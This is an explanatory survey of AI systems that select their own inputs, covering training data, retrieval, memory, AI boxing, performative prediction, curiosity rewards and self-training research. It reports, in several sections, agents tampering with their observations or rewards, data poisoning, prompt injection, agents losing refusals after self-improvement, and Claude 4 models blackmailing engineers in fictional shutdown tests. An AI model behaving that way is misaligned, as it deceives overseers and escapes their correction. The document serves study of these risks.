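# AI systems that choose their own inputs: open internet access, unfiltered data and the safeguards proposed

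## What an AI system takes in and who chooses it

An AI system such as ChatGPT is built around a model, a large neural network that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network affect each other. Developers add other components, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. Information can reach the finished system by several routes, called input channels. These include training data, users' prompts, web pages returned by a search, results from other tools, and whatever the system has stored from earlier work.

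People used to choose most of this material, but they now share the choice with the systems, which run searches, open links, save files and produce text for training other models. Self-selected input is material that the system, not a person, chose to read or train on. Unsupervised intake is material that no person or independent check reviews before it affects the system. (The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which means learning from unlabelled data.) Self-selected input often goes unreviewed, but a page that a system picked may pass through a filter before the system reads it, and a developer may train a system on millions of pages that nobody has read.

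### The input channels

An AI system takes in the most data at the start, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers and data workers select the corpus, drawing on text from across the internet, and filter it to reduce harmful content and duplicates. Removing chosen kinds of material before the model is trained on it is called data filtering.

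Nobody can review such a corpus by reading it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a fairly small model pretrained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 250 words a minute, and assuming three words to every four tokens, one person would need about 6,500 working years to read them all. Mistakes are also hard to undo. Each document shifts the weights slightly, and deleting it afterwards does not change the finished model. The dependable remedy is to train again without it, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

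Post-training, the next stage, also changes the model's weights. It turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent (a model that takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser) and teaches it what to refuse. Developers and paid workers write example answers for the model to imitate, or they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The training material is easier to inspect than a pretraining corpus, and a developer who dislikes the result can go back to a copy of the model saved before this stage. But people choose less of the training material than they used to, because developers increasingly use artificially generated data, including the outputs of stronger models.

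In the talkie project, modern influence came in through the grading of the model's answers. Levine and colleagues wanted a conversational model free of that influence, so they avoided off-the-shelf modern chat data and built its first practice exchanges from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers in a reinforcement stage. An earlier, smaller version came out of that stage speaking in listicles.

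Developers can also train an existing model on new raw text, which is called continued pretraining. As with pretraining, there is usually too much text for people to review, and the only clean way to undo the changes to the weights is to restore an earlier copy of the model.

The remaining channels do not change the model's weights. The context is the text a model can draw on while producing an answer: the user's question, any attached files, and standing instructions from the developer. Users and developers choose most of it, a person can read all of it, and its direct effect ends with the conversation. Context also does little to remove what a model learned in training. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using models trained on historical text to study the human mind, telling a present-day model to behave as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably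 remove what it learned about later events.

Retrieval, which means fetching documents or web pages and placing them in the context, gives the system some of the choice over its inputs. The developer decides whether to connect a model to the web or to a database of recent facts. The model then writes the search query, a search service ranks the results, and the model opens some of them. An agent may repeat this cycle many times in one task. People can use a log to check what the system read, but often only after it has acted on the material. Removing a page from the context is easy, but doesn't undo actions the system took because of it, such as sending an email.

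Stored memory is text or files that a system saves in one session and reads in another. The system itself often decides what to keep. An entry can affect every session that loads it. Deleting a wrong entry ends that effect, but someone must first know that the entry exists and recognize that it is wrong.

### One forum thread, three channels

Suppose posters on a health forum urge each other to stop taking a prescribed heart drug and take large doses of a supplement instead.

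As a training document, the thread is one item among billions. Its effect on the model depends on how often other pages in the corpus repeat or contradict its claim. If the model does learn the claim, it may repeat it months later in an answer that gives no sign of the source. The claim can also spread to later uses of the model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a study of medical language models, points out that clinical researchers often use pretrained models to summarise clinical notes or extract information from health records. The paper warns that an attacker could change how such models behave by manipulating their training data. A careless thread is a weaker threat than a planned attack and probably does little on its own, but it also reaches the model through the training data.

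If the model instead retrieves the thread as a web page, the full wording sits in the context next to the user's question, so a single bad source can dominate an answer. However, the user may see a link and recognise that the source is a forum. The thread affects later users only if a search returns it again, and the operator can block the site the same day. Retrieval also creates a risk of prompt injection, whatever the thread's subject. If someone has planted text in the thread that reads like a command, the model may mistake it for an instruction it should follow.

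The third case combines the other two and is a small example of feedback between a system and its data. An agent researching the drug retrieves the thread, judges it useful and saves a note on it. Later sessions load the note as background. Months later, the developer trains the model on the agent's saved files, and the advice becomes part of the model's weights. Blocking the forum or deleting the note no longer helps at that point. Unless the system recorded the thread's address, a reviewer looking at the training set may see only a summary in the system's own words.

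### Three kinds of harm

The thread could do damage in more than one way, and the safeguards against each differ.

One kind of harm is that the system learns something dangerous, such as the false belief about a drug in the thread. Biosecurity specialists worry instead about accurate information, because a correct account of how to make a pathogen more transmissible could help a user, or the system itself, do great harm.

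A change in a model's dispositions is harder to spot. Dispositions are tendencies in how a model behaves across many subjects, such as how readily it refuses, flatters or deceives. A model trained on thousands of threads in which confident amateurs overrule doctors might become more reckless about electrical wiring or tax, subjects that don't come up in the threads. A developer who checked only its medical answers would miss this.

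Finally, the system's reading can affect the outside world. Opening a live page sends a request to a server, and the address in that request can carry private data out. A page may also lead an agent to fill in a form, download a program or buy something. All of this can happen without any change in the weights or any dangerous knowledge. This kind of harm is the most directly relevant to the 2026 decisions to cut internet access.

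Data filtering can address what a model learns in training, and perhaps its dispositions, but it doesn't prevent this outward harm. An offline web cache is a stored, searchable copy of web pages that a model can browse without contacting real sites. It prevents the requests, but the copy still contains the bad advice about the heart drug. Site restrictions fall between these two. A blocklist bars the system from the listed sites, while an allowlist limits it to them. Either can keep out the forum if the person writing the list has thought of it.

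### The idea of restricting what an AI knows

Proposals to control an AI by controlling its information are older than chatbots. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, lists "no external input" among his rules for creating very intelligent machines. Developers would build the machines inside simulated worlds and go slowly. They would watch the simulations without letting the machines see their reactions, since a superintelligence that saw them could work out how to persuade people to let it out. Chalmers accepted that a perfect seal was impossible, because people design the simulated world and its design reveals something about them.

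Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He sorts ways of limiting what an AI can do into four groups, which John Danaher summarised that year for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Boxing confines the system. Incentive methods give the system reasons to cooperate. Tripwires shut it down when it shows signs of danger. Stunting weakens it by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or limiting the information it receives. In the extreme case of limiting information, the system has received only facts about one narrow field, such as peptide chemistry.

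Bostrom doubts that this would contain a superintelligence, because any body of facts also reveals things beyond its own subject. A database on peptides also shows which instruments chemists own, what they have chosen to measure and what somebody has left out. A capable reasoner could use these clues to start to infer the state of human science and the kind of society that funds it. It could also examine its own design, or deduce some things with no data at all. Bostrom therefore thinks it imprudent to make limits on information the main check on a superintelligence. He is more favourable to some forms of stunting, such as limiting the hardware, which he suggests might serve as supporting measures during development.

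A lightly stunted system may still be clever enough to get round its limits, but heavy stunting leaves ordinary software that nobody wants. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, adds that restrictions may only buy time, because a less careful developer can build an unrestricted system that overtakes the restricted one. According to the notes, this could be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might turn out to be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one.

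The blogger and computational physicist titotal argues that intelligence cannot replace observations that suit the question. titotal was responding to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once suggested that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move towards each other, so the video is, if anything, evidence against the idea that masses attract. The apples do attract each other, with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance to measure this kind of attraction. titotal grants that no real system would be anywhere near so short of data.

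Experiments on language models give Bostrom's objection some support. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can recover a fact that its training text never states. In one experiment, researchers further trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions without writing out any reasoning. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o first learned descriptions of fictitious chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced sample text in its training data. The effect did not appear for every behaviour tested, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did not show it at all. Both models are now old, so that failure is weak evidence about current ones.

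In the Paris experiment, though, the hints were enough because the model had already learned a good deal of geography in pretraining. Removing one fact from otherwise complete training data is thus a much weaker restriction than withholding the whole field, as Bostrom's peptide chemist would face.

Talkie comes closer to that second case. Levine and colleagues restricted its pretraining to English text from before 1931, then gave models of this kind a few sample Python programs and 100 attempts at each of a set of coding problems. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to one of the samples. In the best example, a model turned a routine for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This was a real but very modest inference by a model far less capable than frontier models.

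The project also gives some idea of how restricting training data affects performance. On average, talkie did worse than a model with the same architecture and training compute that was trained on the modern web. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge, and the two models were similar in basic language and number skills. Some of the remaining gap may come from bad scans of old pages rather than from the missing decades. The restriction was also incomplete. Later text can enter such a corpus in ways such as misdated documents and modern introductions to old books, and talkie picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany despite a filter built to catch anachronisms.

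*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's. Using a mathematical model of an agent that updates its predictions as evidence arrives, it argues that an agent can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting its own code. It therefore rejects the scenario in which an AI rewrites itself into a superintelligence and destroys humanity, and recommends focusing on policy for data access and storage instead. If the paper is right, what a system can read limits its power more than Bostrom allowed, and a system that chooses what it reads has some control over that limit.

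## What changes when a system selects its own inputs

Most of the mathematics of machine learning assumes that a model has no influence over its training data. The examples come from a distribution D, which gives the probability of each possible example. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, to minimize the average loss, where the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an example z. D stays the same however training goes, just as a set of encyclopedia articles doesn't change with how well a model learns from it.

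A system that selects its own inputs breaks this assumption. Its choices depend on its current parameters θ, so its data come from a distribution D(θ) that can shift whenever θ does. Each update changes the next batch, which changes the update after that.

### The retraining loop

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when loops of this kind stabilize. They studied predictions that affect what they predict. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A system that chooses what it reads usually changes which part of the world it sees, not the world itself. The paper's notation covers both cases because it only requires the data to depend on the model.

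If each round fits a new model to the data that the previous model brought in, the rule is:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θₜ)

A fixed point is a θ that this rule returns unchanged, because the model is already the best fit to the data it brings in. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

One of their examples is a coin that responds to forecasts. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster who starts at 50% sees heads 70% of the time and moves the forecast to 70%. That raises the true chance to 74%, the next forecast raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the true chance. But a forecast of about 83% would have the lowest average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188 at 75%. It would be wrong, since the true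 chance would rise only to about 77%, but the error would still fall because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on data it influences converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with no flat stretches) and the data do not react too sharply to the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the condition as εβ/γ < 1, where ε limits how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. The losses of large neural networks are not convex, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for a language model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends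 the idea of stability to a mixture of several models and reports a result that holds however the data react.

A stable model can also be a bad one. A retraining loop can have more than one stable point, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, so where it ends up may depend on where it started. A commenter on the forum essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* describes a chatbot that researches facts and then trains its successor only on text that agrees with its findings. If the research produces a false finding, the successor never sees the text that could correct it, and retraining preserves the mistake.

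### A small preference, repeated

Suppose a system takes half its input from source A and half from source B. It slightly prefers A, and each round of training multiplies the odds of choosing A by 1.1. After one round, A supplies 52.4%. After 24 rounds, the odds are 1.1²⁴, or about 9.8 to 1, and A supplies about 91%. The share never rises by more than about 2.4 percentage points in a round, so someone who compared each batch only with the one before could easily miss the drift.

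| Round | Share of A, free choice | Share of A, with 30% reserved for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 64% | 64% |
| 12 | 76% | 70% |
| 24 | 91% | 70% |
| 48 | 99% | 70% |

This loop has two fixed points, all A and all B, but only all A is attracting. Even if A started at 1% of the intake, it would eventually replace B.

In the last column, the developer reserves 30% of every batch for B, and the share of A climbs until the ninth round and then stops at 70%. The quota works because it does not depend on θ, so training cannot change it. The preference remains, though, and the drift resumes if the developer lifts the quota. If the system still chooses which pages to take from B, a similar drift can happen within the reserved 30%.

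The constant 1.1 is a simplification. A system that selected a source less often as it mastered the material would swing back towards B, while one whose preference for A strengthened with every batch would drift faster. The outcome depends largely on what training rewards.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Researchers sometimes add a curiosity reward, which the agent computes itself, so that the agent explores even where the task provides no reward. In a version Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, this reward is the error in the agent's prediction of what it will observe next, so worse predictions bring larger rewards.

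Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors works well when the errors come from inexperience, because they shrink as the agent learns and it moves on. Errors caused by chance don't shrink. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict their exact movements, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching them, even though they have no bearing on anything it does. This is usually called the noisy TV problem, after a television showing static.

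In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested whether randomness could distract a curiosity-driven agent. They had not seen this problem in ordinary video games, so they put a TV in a simulated maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

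The trap requires a reward for raw prediction error and a source of surprise that the agent can keep returning to. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model or a partial view of the scene has the same effect as true randomness, since anything the agent cannot learn to predict looks like noise to it. A web crawler with this reward might keep collecting lottery results.

Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward improvement, measured as the error before an update minus the error after it. An agent watching static earns almost no reward, because its predictions can barely improve. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) refines this by subtracting an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited training. A second network learns the estimate, which is easier than learning to predict the world because it only has to estimate how hard each step is to predict. In a small grid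 world that mixed learnable and random steps, agents with this reward learned faster than agents rewarded for raw error and ended up predicting the world more accurately. Another remedy, ignoring whatever the agent cannot affect, is less dependable. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it fails when the agent can control the source of the noise, for example with a TV remote.

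### An agent that edits what it observes

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered an agent that can rewrite its observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The box runs any program the agent gives it, but at first it passes everything through unchanged.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" describes what four idealised agents would do with a box that lets them alter their own observations. A reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show the maximum reward. An agent with a fixed goal feeds itself observations that satisfy the goal. An agent that scores points for correct predictions writes itself a sequence that is easy to predict, which is the reverse of the noisy-TV problem, where a curious agent keeps watching noise because it can't predict it. Only an agent that seeks knowledge, by ruling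 out as many wrong theories of its environment as possible, has reason to leave the box mostly alone, because it learns nothing about the outside world from a sequence it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau also estimate when the reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it switches by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects half the maximum reward without the box would switch by the time it was two-thirds sure. For an agent that already expects nearly the maximum, this limit is close to certainty.

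Ring and Orseau assume agents with unlimited computing power, which nobody can build, and at first they also assume that nothing can harm an agent that ignores the world. When they drop the second assumption and let the environment alter the agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent still has reason to fake its reward. But it must also protect the code that lets it collect the reward, so under some conditions it acts just like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

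*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a less extreme version called input tampering. The program that computes the reward relies on observations of the world, such as a camera image. An agent tampers with its input when it changes how those observations relate to the facts that matter for the task, in ways the designer did not intend. A self-driving car, for example, might stop driving after finding a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. In the paper's worked example, an agent earns reward for each diamond visible in a goal area, and it earns the most by effectively taping pictures of diamonds to its camera.

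This failure can occur only if the agent can influence its observations, is capable enough to find the trick, and chooses actions for the reward they bring later. The agent has less incentive to use the trick if it steers by the same camera that feeds the reward program, because the taped pictures block its own view. Separate cameras remove that deterrent. A system that curates its own training data and also supplies the evidence for grading the result is vulnerable to much the same problem.

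Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies. The reward program could examine the full history of actions and observations and so detect the agent fetching the fake pictures. Or it could base the reward on the agent's estimate of where the diamonds are, since an agent that has just taped up a picture still has reason to keep an accurate estimate for planning. The second remedy works only if the reward program can read that estimate correctly and the observations sometimes reveal where the diamonds really are. Both conditions are hard to guarantee when the estimate is inside a large neural network.

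### Making the data easier

A learner can also raise its score without faking anything, by changing what it has to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news service that predicts which articles people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers with varied tastes and keeping the predictable ones. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. Such a shift can be harmless or useful, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. It is a problem when it improves the score in a way the designer did not want.

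The researchers tested for this with a simple task. A learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then kept the same measure of success but added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners in large groups now often gave the wrong answer, because selection favoured those whose errors made later rounds easier.

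An outer loop is not always necessary. In another test, a learner was meant to value only immediate reward but could give some up to improve its next round. Q-learning, a standard method, persistently made that trade in three of five runs.

In a simulated news service, the outer loop produced more accurate predictions but also faster and larger changes in readers' interests. The extra shift appeared only with learners whose accuracy was above 60%. The researchers had programmed the readers to respond to what they saw, so this is evidence about the learning method, not about real audiences. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier changes, nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

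This failure occurs only if the learner's outputs affect its later data, its score comes from that altered data, and some part of training picks up the delayed benefit. Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best are running an outer training loop by hand. Scoring the model on a fixed test set that it cannot influence removes much of the incentive to alter the data.

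### Models that write their own exercises

Despite these risks, there are good reasons to let a system choose its inputs. Burda and colleagues got mostly good results from agents driven by curiosity. Across 54 simulated environments, many agents learned useful behaviour with no outside reward, and one got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In the nine-room maze without the television, agents rewarded only for reaching the exit never found it, while those also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers suspect that games suit curiosity because designers arrange them to lead players on to new things, whereas nobody has arranged the web that way.

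Language models can now do something similar by writing their own exercises. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes small programming puzzles, such as working out what a program will output for a given input, and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check that each puzzle is valid and each answer is correct, so the model does not mark its own work.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts. The reward is zero if the solver always or never gets the puzzle right. Otherwise it is one minus the success rate, so a puzzle solved once in eight tries gets 0.875 and one solved seven times in eight gets 0.125. This deals with two of the problems above, because impossible puzzles bring no reward, unlike static, and the model cannot raise its reward with trivial ones.

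Training on these puzzles raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for one model with seven billion parameters and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code. On a combined measure of mathematics and coding, the code version also beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. This method saves human labour, but "zero data" describes only this stage of training. The models had already been pretrained on human text, and people had designed the puzzle types and the checker.

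*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model rewrites a passage as training material for itself. The model proposes several "self-edits", which contain new text and sometimes settings for the training run. The researchers apply each edit, test the updated model, and reward the edits that help. When the model had to answer questions about a passage without seeing it again, its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Its own material also worked better than material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, possibly because a model is better than an outside author at spelling out the points it would otherwise miss.

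SEAL still leaves people a good deal of control, because the model writes only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. The follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), explains that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers new data, but it keeps the same limit on what the model writes.

### Safety after self-training

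A model can change in ways that puzzle scores do not measure. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model in their experiments occasionally wrote alarming reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects more systematically by comparing models and agents before and after several kinds of self-improvement.

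All the tested models from Absolute Zero and a similar project became less safe after training on self-generated data. When the researchers reran the Absolute Zero method for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. It declined even when the puzzles contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of its original level. These results compare the same model before and after training, so they do not separate the effect of a model choosing its own exercises from the effect of further training on a narrow subject.

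Refusal rates can also fall without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on a large Qwen model summarised lessons from its own past work, and the researchers put these notes into its context. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before the notes were added and 54.4% afterwards. Telling it to treat the notes as references and not as rules raised the rate to 66.9%.

In a simulated customer-service job, an agent stored its past cases and customers' ratings over 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It soon began offering refunds to please people, and its safety score collapsed at round 60. This is close to the two-source example, with good ratings in place of the factor of 1.1, except that a single case was enough to start the change. The result comes from one simulation with ten test questions,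 so the timing means little.

Outside material can also carry malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of popular software projects and presented them to agents as tools the agents had found online. The best of six models rejected only 7.3% of them. Prompting it to check for safety beforehand raised that rate to 69%. The way a system chooses among its own drafts can also affect safety. After one group of agents optimised its working routine for coding, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because a step that picked the best of three drafts favoured the most detailed one.

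The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. The difference between gradual and sudden declines is more informative, because the two call for different checks. Regular testing can catch a gradual decline but may miss a sudden one caused by a single bad memory.

### Where people can break the loop

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes limits on systems that change their own behaviour without a training process that involves a person. In a closed loop, a system's outputs feed back into its inputs. If a person must make the improvements instead, that person has a chance to notice and object. The essay concedes that two systems without feedback can form a loop when connected, and that a language model with fixed weights can still form one through its memory.

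One commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it makes the system safe by crippling it. Another pointed out that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, with hard limits on how far and how fast the controller may adjust anything. Those limits resemble the quota on source B because the loop keeps running but cannot change them.

Shao and colleagues recommend similar checks for agents that modify themselves. They say developers should log every change, save earlier versions, and run safety tests before a change goes live. How often the tests run also matters. The refund habit formed somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, so testing every ten rounds could have left the agent giving away money for most of that time.

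## How pretraining text shapes later behaviour

Regular testing can show that an agent has changed, but not whether its starting point was good. Much of that starting point comes from pretraining. The pretraining corpus contains much writing about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers, and a model trained on it may behave partly as those texts describe.

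### From description to conduct

A base model, which has been through pretraining alone, continues whatever text a user supplies. Suppose the text begins "You are an AI assistant" and goes on to describe an engineer who is about to shut the assistant down. The most likely continuation depends on what AI systems do in similar situations in the stories and articles in the corpus. If the model's output controls an email account, its prediction of what an AI would do becomes an action, which can cause harm even if the model has no wish to survive.

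Even if the corpus does not contain that exact scene, a general claim in it, such as that AI systems resist shutdown, could carry over to new situations, much as the inferred fact did in the Paris experiment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call the resulting tendency an alignment prior, meaning the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona. Aligned behaviour is, roughly, what the people responsible for the system intend. If a base model playing an AI assistant accepts shutdown in 70% of its continuations and sabotages it in 30%, those percentages are its prior for that persona in that situation. The same model playing a nurse may have a quite different prior. Self-fulfilling misalignment occurs when pretraining text about misbehaving AI pushes the prior towards misbehaviour.

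Post-training changes these tendencies, but its examples cover only some situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this limited coverage is the main reason Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. The models' safety training was mostly ordinary chats, whereas the tests gave them tools to act with. The researchers suggest that the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, as one would expect if the safety training had mainly shaped the Claude character. However, it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

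*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises a harder problem. At the start of post-training, a model might take "AI assistant" to mean a character that is aligned or one that only pretends to be. Both characters would give the same answers during training, so training would have nothing to correct. The argument is theoretical, and the experiments below mostly measure what models choose openly.

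### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues tested the effect of AI-related text by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on datasets that differed in what they contained about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stretch of pretraining that uses longer and better documents.

The first version used unfiltered data. For the second, a keyword filter removed documents that named AI companies or famous fictional machines, or that mentioned an intelligent machine alongside a word such as "kills". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. They had prioritised thoroughness over precision, and the filter also removed a podcast transcript that mostly promoted a networking course.

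The other two versions kept the unfiltered data and added about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one version's documents the AI chooses the misaligned action, and in the other's it chooses the aligned one.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the AI's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered similar scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and test whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents did not cover.

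The table gives the share of misaligned choices. In the last two rows, the synthetic documents appeared only after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens of training text, and made up half of that text.

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained and told to be helpful, honest and harmless, article questions |
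|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding aligned examples to the base model's data worked far better than filtering, and the benefit carried over to the textbook questions. Adding misaligned examples throughout had a small effect on the article questions and none on the others.

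Guessing would also produce scores near 50%. The unfiltered model was the most likely to choose an answer by its position. Because the researchers presented every question in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% may therefore reflect indecision as much as a leaning towards misconduct, and the rise to 51% is weak evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. The 74% in the fifth row is much better evidence, because guessing cannot explain it.

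The type of document also mattered. Tice and colleagues added public-domain novels rewritten to include a virtuous AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the synthetic documents, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things, or because the synthetic documents closely resembled the test questions. The aligned documents also lowered average scores on seven standard ability tests by two to four percentage points.

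### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned documents throughout still had a much lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered one, at 9% against 34%. Further training on code and multiple-choice questions did not remove this advantage. But the documents gave no protection when the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which made all of them misbehave on unrelated subjects.

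Without that instruction, the same model's rate of misaligned choices rose slightly in post-training, from 9% to 13%. The researchers blame the safety examples, which mostly dealt with users' harmful requests rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. OLMo 2, a model of about the same size that the Allen Institute for AI trained without these documents, made misaligned choices only 8% of the time when given the same instruction. The documents greatly improved a weak baseline, but other training can evidently reach a similar score.

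Surprisingly, the model trained throughout on stories of misaligned AI (third row) ended up better than the unfiltered model, at 27% against 35% without the instruction and 21% against 34% with it. It also did better on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because adding the same kind of documents at the end had the opposite effect and left the model at 46%. Part of the improvement also came before post-training, when the model's misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining. The share of misalignment documents had not changed, and the researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up. Each version was trained only once, so chance could account for some of the improvement.

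### Why some toxic text can help

The idea that bad examples can make a model easier to correct comes from work on toxic language by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, starts from the observation that a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Developers can make the output less toxic by shifting the activations away from that direction, a method called steering.

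Steering causes side effects when directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept i as its entanglement:

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length one, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical language. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from medical language, and the model may get worse at medicine. With an overlap of 0.3, the same change would do much less harm.

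When a network has to fit N concepts into M dimensions, and M is less than N, some overlap is unavoidable. The largest overlap is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 for the 12 concepts and four dimensions in the researchers' toy network. In practice the average was around 0.8, and a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more than the rest. Its overlap fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of it.

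Researchers trained language models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum that contains a good deal of abuse. With 10% toxic data, the base model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100 on one test. Weak steering lowered the score to 16 for that model and 36 for the model trained only on clean text. Strong steering lowered the clean model's score to 20, but harmed its general language prediction more than weak steering did. The toxic data also helped with other methods, although the gain was less than two points with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

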